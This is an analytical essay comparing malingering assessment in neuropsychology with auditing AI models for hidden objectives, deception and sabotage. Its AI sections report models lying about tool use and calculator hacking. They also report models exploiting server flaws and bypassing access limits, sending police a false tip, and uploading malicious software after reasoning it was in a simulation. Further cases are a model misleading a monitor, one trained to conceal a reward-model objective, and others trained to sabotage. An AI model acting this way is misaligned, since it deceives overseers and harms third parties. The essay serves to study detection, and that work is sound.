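Medical records show how serious an injury was and whether the complaints began soon after it. School and work records show how well the person functioned before, which keeps a clinician from attributing an earlier weakness to the injury. Relatives and colleagues can describe the person's ordinary day. Clinicians also watch how people behave in the waiting room, and insurers sometimes hire investigators to film claimants. Under the Slick criteria, which most of the compensation studies used, a mismatch between test scores and any of these sources counts as evidence of exaggeration.

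A bookkeeper might say that a mild head injury 18 months ago destroyed her memory. She says she can't follow a conversation, and she scores very badly on a memory test. A video shows her running a market stall, where she takes several orders at once, gives the right change and reminds a customer what he bought the week before. Her records show that she never lost consciousness and that she told her doctor after a month that she felt fine. Memory normally improves after a mild head injury, so a severe loss that appears later is hard to explain.

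To weigh the video, a clinician has to ask how often an honest person with the claimed condition would do the same things. Suppose an investigator would film 60% of feigners recalling a customer's earlier order, but only 5% of people whose memory is as bad as she says hers is. A video of her doing so would then have a likelihood ratio of 12. If it only showed her unloading boxes and chatting, the figures might be 90% and 60%, a ratio of 1.5. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody has good ones. But the same reasoning applies to footage of someone driving a familiar route, which is weak evidence of feigned memory loss, however bad it looks in court, because people with severe memory loss often keep old skills.

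How much the investigator filmed also matters. If a genuinely impaired person has one good day in ten, the chance of at least one good day in two weeks is 77% (1 − 0.9<sup>14</sup>). An investigator who films for two weeks and hands over only the 20 minutes in which the claimant looks least impaired could make most genuinely impaired claimants look like frauds.

Collateral sources can be biased too. A husband may expect to share the settlement, and an ex-husband may want the claim to fail. Records often repeat what the patient said, so if three doctors each wrote "severe memory loss", all three may have relied on the patient's own account.

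Even a strong mismatch shows only that the bookkeeper's account is wrong. She may be lying, or she may be anxious and notice every lapse while overlooking everything she remembers. The video can't measure her memory or show whether she spent the next day in bed. Finding no mismatch doesn't prove honesty either, since a careful malingerer can stay indoors.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has developed something like the investigator's video, without the problem of selective filming. Its method, deployment simulation, estimates how a new model will treat users before any of them have met it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

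1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

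The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

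The simulation was also good at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. For prohibited content, such as hate speech, it correctly predicted the direction in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts, was right in seven. That comparison excludes deceptive behaviour, for which results were more mixed. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

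| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. But the simulation predicted a fall in fabricated facts and in calculator hacking, and both rose. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the forecast.

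The simulation was about as accurate overall as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It beat that assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with a smaller error on eight of them. Developers care most about these behaviours, but nobody knows in advance which ones will change that much.

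Most of the largest errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes, so the forecasts were blind, though not strictly made in advance.

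The method did much more to reduce evaluation awareness. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to read transcripts of its own behaviour and identify which came from tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests. Metagaming appeared in the model's written reasoning in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 62% of samples from tests for scheming and 76% from tests for reward hacking. Reducing awareness matters whether it makes models behave better or worse, and in OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use, models did worse in the tests.

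Agent sessions are harder to replay because the files and websites they involved have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the audit is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. They then showed a judge model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the second model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

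The method could still miss a hidden objective. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The main experiments also replay only one reply, so they would miss a plan that unfolds over many replies. Outside auditors don't have the private conversations, and when the researchers used a public collection from 2023–2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

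### What incidents leave open

Incidents can expose behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several incidents on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment or an access token. They also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

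Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators.

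The incident shows that the model sent the police a false tip, but not that it meant to mislead them. It may have filled in the form with sample text, as someone testing a website types "John Smith" into the name box. It may have mistaken the page for a copy of the real one. Or it may have understood that a detective could read the tip and sent it anyway. Nothing in the published account suggests that the model had anything to gain beyond finishing its task.

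An auditor can test these explanations because they predict different behavior. The auditor could change the prompt to say that detectives read every submission. A model that thought it was entering sample text should then stop, while one that didn't care about the consequences might carry on. A clinician can't test explanations of the bookkeeper's behavior this way, because that Saturday can't be repeated with one detail changed.

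Anthropic ran experiments of this kind on the most serious of its earlier cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code repository. In July, the company had said its models apparently attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude said.

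The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised this only about 1% of the time. The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by that route, and even then it searched for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

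Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and found no evidence of a goal beyond the assigned task. The replays are good evidence of recklessness, because the model's behaviour barely changed when its stated doubts changed, but they are weaker evidence about whether it was sincere.

The model's own account also misled an automated monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers showed the monitor the actions without the model's reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The monitor had been like a doctor who copies a patient's story into the record. An auditor may need the reasoning to detect other kinds of deception, where the actions alone look innocent, so it makes sense to run a monitor both with and without the reasoning.

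### How a deception probe works

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Llama-3.3-70B uses 8,192 numbers per token and has 80 layers. A probe checks these numbers for a pattern that separates deceptive text from honest text.

To train one, researchers need examples of both. A common method gives the model the same simple facts under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. The researchers record the list of numbers **h** at a chosen layer and fit a set of weights **w** and a constant *b*:

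$$P(\text{deceptive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

Fitting sets the weights so that this value is close to 1 for the deceptive examples and close to 0 for the honest ones. To check a new answer, the researchers calculate a score for each token, average the scores and compare the result with a cut-off. A high score means the model's activity resembles its activity on the deceptive training examples. The model may still not be hiding anything, and if it is, the score doesn't identify what.

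In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained two probes to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B, one on contrasting instructions and the other on simple role-play scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including one where the model played a trader who concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately underperformed on safety tests. The AUCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that only 1% of ordinary chat replies exceeded, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

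That is a likelihood ratio of at least 95, compared with 6.9 for an average performance validity test. But if one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, a flagged reply has only about a 9% chance of being deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered probes promising for monitoring but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

The false alarm rate may also be an underestimate, because ordinary chat that has nothing to do with deception is an easy comparison group, like the healthy students in early studies of the SIMS. Honest answers about fraud, or honest lines in a detective story, would be a harder test. Even double negatives set off the probes in the sandbagging game. An existing probe also did only slightly better than chance on the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie.

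*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this inconsistency to the instructions used in training. The choice of instruction pair accounted for about 70% of the variation in the probes' performance. Probes aimed at a particular kind of deception were better at detecting it, and the researchers conclude that developers should build specialised probes for the threats they care about instead of looking for a universal one.

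This is plausible because different kinds of deception require a model to do different things. A model invents a fact by producing something false, omits one by leaving something true unsaid, and sandbags by avoiding an answer it knows. There is no obvious reason for all three to produce the same pattern of activity, and probes trained on instructed deception miss some spontaneous deception. However, an auditor using specialised probes has to guess the kind of deception beforehand.

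### The precedent of the polygraph

People have tried to detect lies from bodily responses for about a century. A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers questions. In the most common format, the examiner compares reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to other uncomfortable questions, such as whether the person has ever stolen anything. Lying can cause a strong reaction, but so can the fear of not being believed. Scientists know of no bodily response that occurs only when someone lies.

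The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found that polygraphs distinguish lies from truth well above chance, but well below perfection, in people with no training in how to beat them. In its example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, a cut-off that caught eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Tightening the criteria so that only about 40 innocent people were flagged would mean missing eight of the spies.

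A probe can go wrong in the same way. An instruction to be dishonest may also activate a model's representations of role-play, wrongdoing or unusual conversations, and the probe may detect any of these instead of deception. Such a probe can be highly accurate on examples like those it was trained on, where these representations accompany deception, and still fail when a model deceives without them.

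Researchers have better ways to investigate than polygraph examiners do. They can test a probe on honest fiction and honest discussions of crime as often as they like. They can also push a model's activity along the direction the probe found and see whether the model's answers become more or less honest, as Luikham did. If the answers do change in this way, the direction at least influences deception, though it could still represent something broader, such as a tendency to play a role.

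Internal readings can be ambiguous, as Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 shows. The researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. Of the 234 actions in which the model described its environment as simulated in its reasoning, 44 (19%) carried a signal that the environment was real. The model may have had doubts it didn't write down, but the translations sometimes contain fabrications, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. When the model answered questions about what it was doing, some translations described it as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have described the text.

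### The training record

AI developers have close to a complete record of what shaped their models, including the training text, the tasks, the grading rules, the model's attempts and versions of the model saved during training. Nobody has such a record of everything a person has read and been rewarded or punished for. In Anthropic's auditing game, the only team to fail was the one without the training data. One team's result proves little, but the other teams could look for the source of the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

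Anthropic also searched this record for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It used an automated classifier to find training episodes in which the model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the largest group, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check the constraint. The classifier flagged 3.4% of episodes early in the reinforcement learning stage and 2.0% late in it. If training had directly rewarded the habit, the rate would probably have risen.

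A narrower search targeted the pattern seen in the incident, in which the model treats bad behaviour as acceptable because the situation is simulated. The pattern occurred in about 0.025% of episodes, mostly in computer tasks where a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. Anthropic found no single root cause.

I'd be wrong to call this a clean bill of health.

The classifier could only find reasoning that the model had written down. A habit learned on one kind of task can also appear on another, and Anthropic suspects that models that learn to cheat on flawed training tasks become more willing to cross boundaries elsewhere.

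Developers can test such a suspicion by training another model. Anthropic had already trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged cheating, then given it a simulated exercise that it could complete only by attacking an outside company. The model attacked the company in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. This is much better evidence of what such training can do than a correlation in the record, but it does not show what happened to Mythos 5.

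The training record also can't establish what a model learned. Two goals can earn the same reward throughout training and produce different behavior only afterwards, such as always following a rule and following it only when watched. And an auditor has to know what to look for among millions of episodes, and usually needs the developer's permission to search them.

### Which evidence is hardest to shape

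Behaviour is the easiest of the three for a model to shape, because the model only has to act well when someone might be watching. Deployment simulation makes it hard for the model to tell when that is, but it offers little protection against a model that behaves well almost everywhere and waits for a rare opportunity to misbehave.

A model has less control over its internal activity than over its words, but training can change that activity. If a developer penalises high probe readings, training may produce a model that deceives without triggering the probe, even if the model never tried to evade it.

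The training record is the hardest evidence for a model to shape, because much of it exists before the model does. The exception is the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning, where it could behave well if it recognised that it was being trained. An auditor should therefore give more weight to the tasks and grading rules than to the attempts. Using older models to write those tasks and rules weakens this protection, so a developer that does this should record which model wrote each one.

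## Combining several indicators

A clinician may have records and a dozen validity scores, and an AI auditor may have test results, probe readings and training data. None of these is enough by itself. A good performance validity test misses about three in ten feigners, and at ordinary base rates a failed test is about as likely to come from an honest person as from a deceptive one. More evidence should help, but each added check also gives an honest subject another chance to fail.

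### How false alarms add up

Suppose that every check has a specificity of 90% and that the checks err independently. An honest person passes all five of five checks with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, and so fails at least one 41% of the time. The probability of failing at least *k* of *n* checks is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, 0.1^{\,j}\; 0.9^{\,n-j}$$

| Checks given | Honest people who fail at least one | At least two | At least three |
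|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 1% | – |
| 5 | 41% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 7% |
| 17 | 83% | 52% | 24% |

A clinician who gave ten checks and treated any failure as suspicious would suspect two-thirds of honest people. Requiring two failures works well with five checks, but with ten it still flags a quarter of honest people, so the required number of failures has to rise with the number of checks.

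A stricter rule catches fewer feigners, and how many fewer depends on how sensitive each check is. If each check catches 69% of feigners, 97% of feigners will fail at least two of five. If each catches only 30%, as many embedded checks do, 47% will.

### Chaining likelihood ratios

Counting failures ignores the base rate. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* recommends multiplying likelihood ratios instead. A failure on an average performance validity test has a likelihood ratio of 6.9. Starting from a base rate of 16%, one failure raises the probability of invalid performance to 57%, and a second raises it to 90%:

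$$\frac{16}{84} \times 6.9 \times 6.9 \approx 9.1, \qquad \frac{9.1}{1 + 9.1} \approx 90\%$$

Passes also belong in the calculation, though they are easy to leave out. A pass on the same test has a likelihood ratio of 0.34. Someone who fails one test and passes another has a 31% probability of feigning. Someone who fails two of five tests and passes the other three has a probability of only 27%, because a feigner would usually have failed more of them. If a report mentioned the two failures but not the three passes, its readers would calculate a probability of 90%.

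Passing a check is weaker evidence against feigning when the check misses many feigners. If five embedded checks each catch 40% of feigners, someone who fails two and passes three has a 47% probability of feigning. This case is more realistic for someone who fakes on only some tests, like the students who pretended to have ADHD and made most of their mistakes on the attention tests.

### What correlation does to the result

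The 90% figure is correct only if the two tests' errors are independent. That means an honest person who fails one test is no more likely than any other honest person to fail the next, and the same holds among feigners. This assumption often fails for real patients. Someone with severe schizophrenia may fail two memory tests for the same reason, in which case the second failure adds little evidence of feigning.

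Suppose that people in a group, either honest people or feigners, fail each test with probability *p*, and that the two results have correlation ρ within that group. Someone who fails the first test then fails the second with probability *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). The value of *p* is 0.10 for honest people and 0.69 for feigners, and the table uses the same ρ for both groups.

| Correlation | Honest people who fail the second test after failing the first | Likelihood ratio of the second failure | Probability after two failures |
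|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.9 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 3.8 | 83% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.1 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 1.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 57% |

If two tests each fail 10% of honest people and their errors are independent, 1% of honest people will fail both. A correlation of 0.1 between the errors raises that to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to 3.7%.

Clinicians can't measure this correlation in a mixed group of claimants, where two good tests should agree because feigners tend to fail both and honest people tend to pass both. Agreement among people of the same kind causes the problem, and measuring it requires a group of people known to be honest.

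### The two-failure rule and its critics

Clinicians usually call a performance invalid after two or more failures on independent checks. In 2013, Berthelson and colleagues used computer simulation to argue that giving many tests would produce false diagnoses of malingering. Larrabee (2014), in *False-Positive Rates Associated with the Use of Multiple Performance and Symptom Validity*, compared the simulated error rates with failure rates on actual tests. Larrabee concluded that the two-failure rule did not substantially increase false alarms, as did Davis and Millis.

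Bilder, Sugar and Hellemann (2014) re-examined the theory and the published data in *Cumulative False Positive Rates Given Multiple Performance Validity Tests*. According to their opponents, they found too little evidence to support using multiple tests to judge an individual. The *Reply to commentary by bilder, sugar, and helleman (2014 this issue)* (2014) accuses them of reading the research idiosyncratically and holding validity tests to a higher standard than other psychological tests. A higher standard seems reasonable, though, because an honest claimant can lose both benefits and reputation over a false alarm on a validity test, whereas an inaccurate memory score leads to a mistake about someone's memory.

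Defenders of the rule have since said that it applies to batteries of up to seven tests. They estimate that the false alarm rate for these batteries is near 10%, and mostly below it, even in patients with genuine neurological, psychiatric or developmental disorders. Seven independent tests would give a false alarm rate of 15% if each had a specificity of 90%, and 8% if each had a specificity of 93%. Small differences in the specificity of individual tests can therefore lead the two sides to opposite conclusions, and no simulation can show what that specificity is in real patients.

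### Failure rates in adult ADHD

In research on adults assessed for ADHD, the proportion flagged depends heavily on how many failed checks are required. Dong, Koerts and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample at Diagnostic Evaluation*, report that studies using a single check flagged 15% to 49% of these adults, while more recent studies that required several failures flagged 9% to 19%. One of the samples they cite falls outside the second range, with 27.3% failing two tests. Some of these studies found very different rates in the same people, a difference that came from the number of failures required and not from a change in the people's honesty.

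Dong and colleagues gave 17 embedded checks to 464 adults at a German ADHD clinic. The checks came from the same set of computerised tests as the study of students faking ADHD. At least one check flagged 59.1% of the adults, and at least two flagged 32.6%. A group made up entirely of honest people could produce higher figures. The table compares the results with what independent checks would give at failure rates of 10%, the most that the developers of the cut-offs allowed among patients, and 8%, the average that the clinic recorded.

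| Checks failed | Expected if each flags 10% | Expected if each flags 8% | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 83% | 76% | 59% |
| At least two | 52% | 40% | 33% |
| At least four | 8% | 4% | about 10% |

Fewer people than expected failed one or two checks and more failed many, so failures cluster in certain people. Some of them may have underperformed throughout, but others may have been too ill or distracted to do well on several tests. The checks also overlap, since four of the 17 came from a single vigilance test. When failures are counted by test instead of by score, 28.3% of the adults failed at least two tests.

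People who failed the vigilance test's reaction-time check had almost 15 times the odds of failing another check. But only about 15 people failed the reaction-time check, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.9 to 112.

Dong and colleagues suggest requiring four or more failures in a battery this long, partly because the resulting rate of 10% agrees with earlier research. The stricter rule makes sense, but a rule chosen because it gives the expected rate can't also be evidence for that rate.

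Only 2.8% of the adults failed both the performance checks and the questionnaire checks for exaggerated symptoms, close to the 2.2% expected if the two kinds of failure were unrelated. Failing both gives a clinician two separate reasons for concern, but a rule that required both would miss nearly everyone who only underperformed or only exaggerated symptoms.

### The Erdodi Index

Counting failures treats someone who misses a cut-off by one point the same as someone who misses it by ten. In *Multivariate Models of Performance Validity*, Erdodi (2022) tests a method that accounts for the size of each failure. It combines five embedded checks, from tests such as repeating digits, copying a complicated figure and recognising words from a list. Each check gets 0 points for a clear pass, 1 for missing only the most lenient cut-off, and 2 or 3 for missing stricter ones. A total of 0 or 1 is a pass,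 2 or 3 is borderline, and 4 or more is a fail. Nobody can fail on one check alone, since each adds at most 3 points.

Erdodi applied the index to 452 people assessed at a private practice in Canada and compared it with three stand-alone tests. He classed people as credible if they passed all three tests and as non-credible if they failed at least two. Erdodi reports a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 97% for the index. Individually, the five checks had sensitivities of only 28% to 53% at their lenient cut-offs.

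The 65% leaves out everyone with a borderline score. The article's percentages make it possible to reconstruct the counts:

| Index result | Credible | Non-credible | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (0–1) | 242 | 18 | 0.28 |
| Borderline (2–3) | 51 | 29 | 2.1 |
| Fail (4 or more) | 7 | 34 | 18 |

The index identifies 34 of 52 non-credible people, the published 65%, when borderline scores are excluded, but 34 of 81, or 42%, when they are included. A failing score is still strong evidence, and a clinician can use the likelihood ratio for a borderline score instead of counting it as a pass or a fail. With a base rate of 16%, the probability that a person is non-credible is 5% after a pass, 29% after a borderline score and 77% after a fail.

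Even these figures probably overstate how well the combined indicators work, because Erdodi also excluded the 71 people who failed exactly one of the stand-alone tests, and they would have been the hardest to classify. Two of the three stand-alone tests are also very similar, since one is a shorter version of the other with different words. A patient who did badly on one for an innocent reason could easily fail both and count as non-credible.

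Results on another test, the first part of the TOMM, suggest that combining the index with the stand-alone tests is worthwhile. That test flagged 7.5% of people who had passed both the index and the stand-alone tests, 42.9% of those who had failed one of the two, and 63.2% of those who had failed both.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

The most detailed test of combined methods on an AI model is Anthropic's auditing game, in which four teams investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that secretly sought high scores from its reward model. Anthropic's researchers first trained the model on invented documents, including blog posts, company memos and scientific abstracts, about a fictional Oxford study that had discovered biases in reward models. They then trained it on examples of answers that exploited most of these biases, and rewarded it for producing more of them.

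One of the invented biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour. The objective itself therefore gave the model a reason to hide it. The researchers also asked the model questions designed to expose the objective and rewarded it for keeping the objective secret.

To check that the model had learned a general objective, the researchers showed it several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias, such as a liking for blocks of computer code. They then asked about a different article. The model sometimes added a pointless code block to an answer about solar panels. It did this more often when the article about the bias attributed it to reward models than when it named another group, such as mathematicians. In the original Claude, this difference was close to zero.

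A team won by attributing the model's odd behaviour to the reward-model biases and listing more than 90% of them. The table shows how long teams took to discover that the model knew about the biases.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours elapsed | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Internal features | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Internal features and prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
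| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Never discovered it | 14+ | 70+ |

Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable subject. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked up the training texts that most strongly activated the same features. The team checked almost 200 features before one led to the invented documents.

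Team 1's time of 90 minutes was partly luck. Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team, but one member in New York found the documents before most of the others in California had woken up. Anthropic then split the team so that the rest could continue without knowing the answer. Team 1's time is therefore the fastest result from a larger group, and is weak evidence of how long the method usually takes.

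Anthropic also found that an auditor could have located an invented document without using features. A small language model ranked the training texts by their similarity to Team 1's sentence and placed one of the invented documents 20th, without using the audited model. Features did have an advantage when the auditor started from an example of the behaviour. Searching for texts similar to a chocolate omelette recipe finds more recipes, whereas the features active while the audited model wrote such a recipe included some about reward-model bias.

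Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's answer as private notes about what the model should remember not to mention, then let the model continue. In Anthropic's later measurements, 11% of the continuations mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them, and 16% described particular behaviours the model had learned. The team noticed repeated references to reward models and an Oxford study, and planned to search the training data for those terms. It found the documents slightly earlier through a shortcut that a real audit would be unlikely to offer, by searching for "Carlos Mendoza", a name often used by the AI system that wrote the fictional documents.

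Unlike a clinician who counts failed checks, these teams used one method to find a lead and another to test it. Even a weak lead can be useful in this kind of investigation, because a search of the data will quickly show if it is unproductive. Some leads were. Two teams spent time on the model's belief that the year was 2025, an accidental effect of the invented documents, and others looked for secret codes in its habit of mentioning atomic numbers and national populations.

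Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It noticed that the model gave itself an average of 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but it couldn't rule out that someone had trained in each odd habit separately. Its failure suggests that training data matters a great deal, although it was also the only team made up of researchers from outside Anthropic. All three winning teams depended on documents that spelled out the biases, and an objective that arose naturally might leave none. The game also had no harmless model, so it can't show how often the same methods would lead to a false accusation.

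### Automated investigators and AuditBench

An AI investigator can play such a game repeatedly because it can start afresh each time, whereas human teams know the answer after playing once. Anthropic built an investigator that could chat with the model, search the training data and inspect features. It solved the game in only 13% of attempts, and it tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When another layer of the system ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If attempts were independent, just four would give a 43% chance of at least one success. So either the parallel investigators tended to make the same mistakes, or the system failed to recognise some correct answers. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the investigator, so the success rate might be lower on a new game.

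*AuditBench* allows a wider comparison, with each of 14 behaviours planted in four ways. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models on either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or documents that described it, then applied one of two kinds of training against confession. They report that models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts before the training against confession and about 2% after the stronger version of it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

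The method of planting mattered more than most of the tools. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker secrecy training. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. The best tool, which had the model continue a variety of plain texts, succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58%, so its rate on models trained on conversations must have been only about 31%. On the hardest models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain conversation, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

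Extra tools could worsen the results because the investigator's effort was limited. One tool provided summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing system. With these summaries, the investigator noticed more often that a model deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 attempts instead of 17), but less often that a model was concerned for animal welfare (37 instead of 60). Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model themselves about a third as often. Half of them used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which investigators without the summaries almost never raised.

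Another tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest. This tool reduced the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, because the altered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the investigator followed up.

The investigator also left other evidence unused. In two-thirds of the attempts where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did. It performed far better when an auxiliary system generated the prompts and ran them automatically. An auditor comparing tools should therefore measure whether the final verdict improves, not only whether a tool's output contains a clue.

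*AuditBench* also scores generously. The investigator makes ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. Every model in the collection has a planted behaviour, and wrong guesses don't lower the score. This is reasonable for comparing tools, but in a real audit each wrong guess would be an accusation against the model, and an investigator that always made ten guesses would accuse every harmless model of something.

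### When averaging hides the evidence

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and included two harmless versions. They did not train the saboteurs to hide. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a human researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to review the results.

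The researcher classified all five models correctly, assigning a probability of sabotage above 97% to each saboteur and below 50% to each harmless model. The automated auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor had almost always scored individual acts of sabotage correctly, but averaging hid these high scores. If a model sabotages 1% of its tasks, and each case raises a transcript's score from 2 to 9, the average rises by only 0.07. The harmless models also behaved erratically enough to hide a difference that small.

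Treating the single worst transcript as decisive would cause the opposite problem. If the auditor wrongly flagged one innocent transcript in 1,000, a harmless model would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm over 2,100 transcripts. The human researcher avoided both problems by using the automated scores to choose which transcripts to read, then judging whether the highest-scoring ones really showed sabotage.

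The AI Security Institute explains that in the sandbagging game, false alarms on the harmless models made the investigators less confident in their probes. The investigators might have done better to give the probes less weight instead of setting them aside, since a check with many false alarms can still change the odds that a model is sandbagging.

### A thousand runs are still one evaluee

Auditors can run a model as often as they like, but the resulting precision can be misleading. A thousand runs of a single model can accurately measure how often it sets off a check, but not whether models that set off the check are usually deceptive.

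Suppose an odd habit makes 10% of harmless models trigger a probe every time, 69% of deceptive models also trigger it every time, and the remaining models never do. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 6.9. An auditor who tests a model ten times and gets ten alarms might multiply ten such ratios and arrive at a combined ratio of about 245 million. But a harmless model with the habit would also produce ten alarms, so the correct ratio is still 6.9. A clinician would make the same mistake by giving a patient the same memory test ten times and counting each failure as independent evidence.

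Repeated runs help when individual results are partly random, and an auditor needs many runs to find rare behaviour. However, they can't replace a larger number of different models.

The same problem affects benchmarks. *AuditBench* has 896 attempts for each set of tools, 16 for each of 56 models. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 35.5% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. But they cover only 14 behaviours, and some behaviours are much easier to find than others. If the success rates for individual behaviours had a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin for a new set of similar behaviours would be about 17 points. Comparisons between sets of tools are more reliable, because each set is tested on the same models.

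Even for the 14 behaviours, the main results all come from versions of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Oak, one of the sandbagging models, was also built from it, as was the version of the model with the reward-model objective that Anthropic later released publicly. A method could do well on all three because of some peculiarity of Llama, and the agreement would look like independent confirmation.

### Judges that share a blind spot

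AI systems also do much of the judging in audits. If three judges each miss 20% of deceptive transcripts and their errors are independent, only 0.8% of deceptive transcripts will get past all three. If the judges all miss the same transcripts, 20% will. Judges built on the same underlying model, or given the same instructions, are likely to be closer to the second case.

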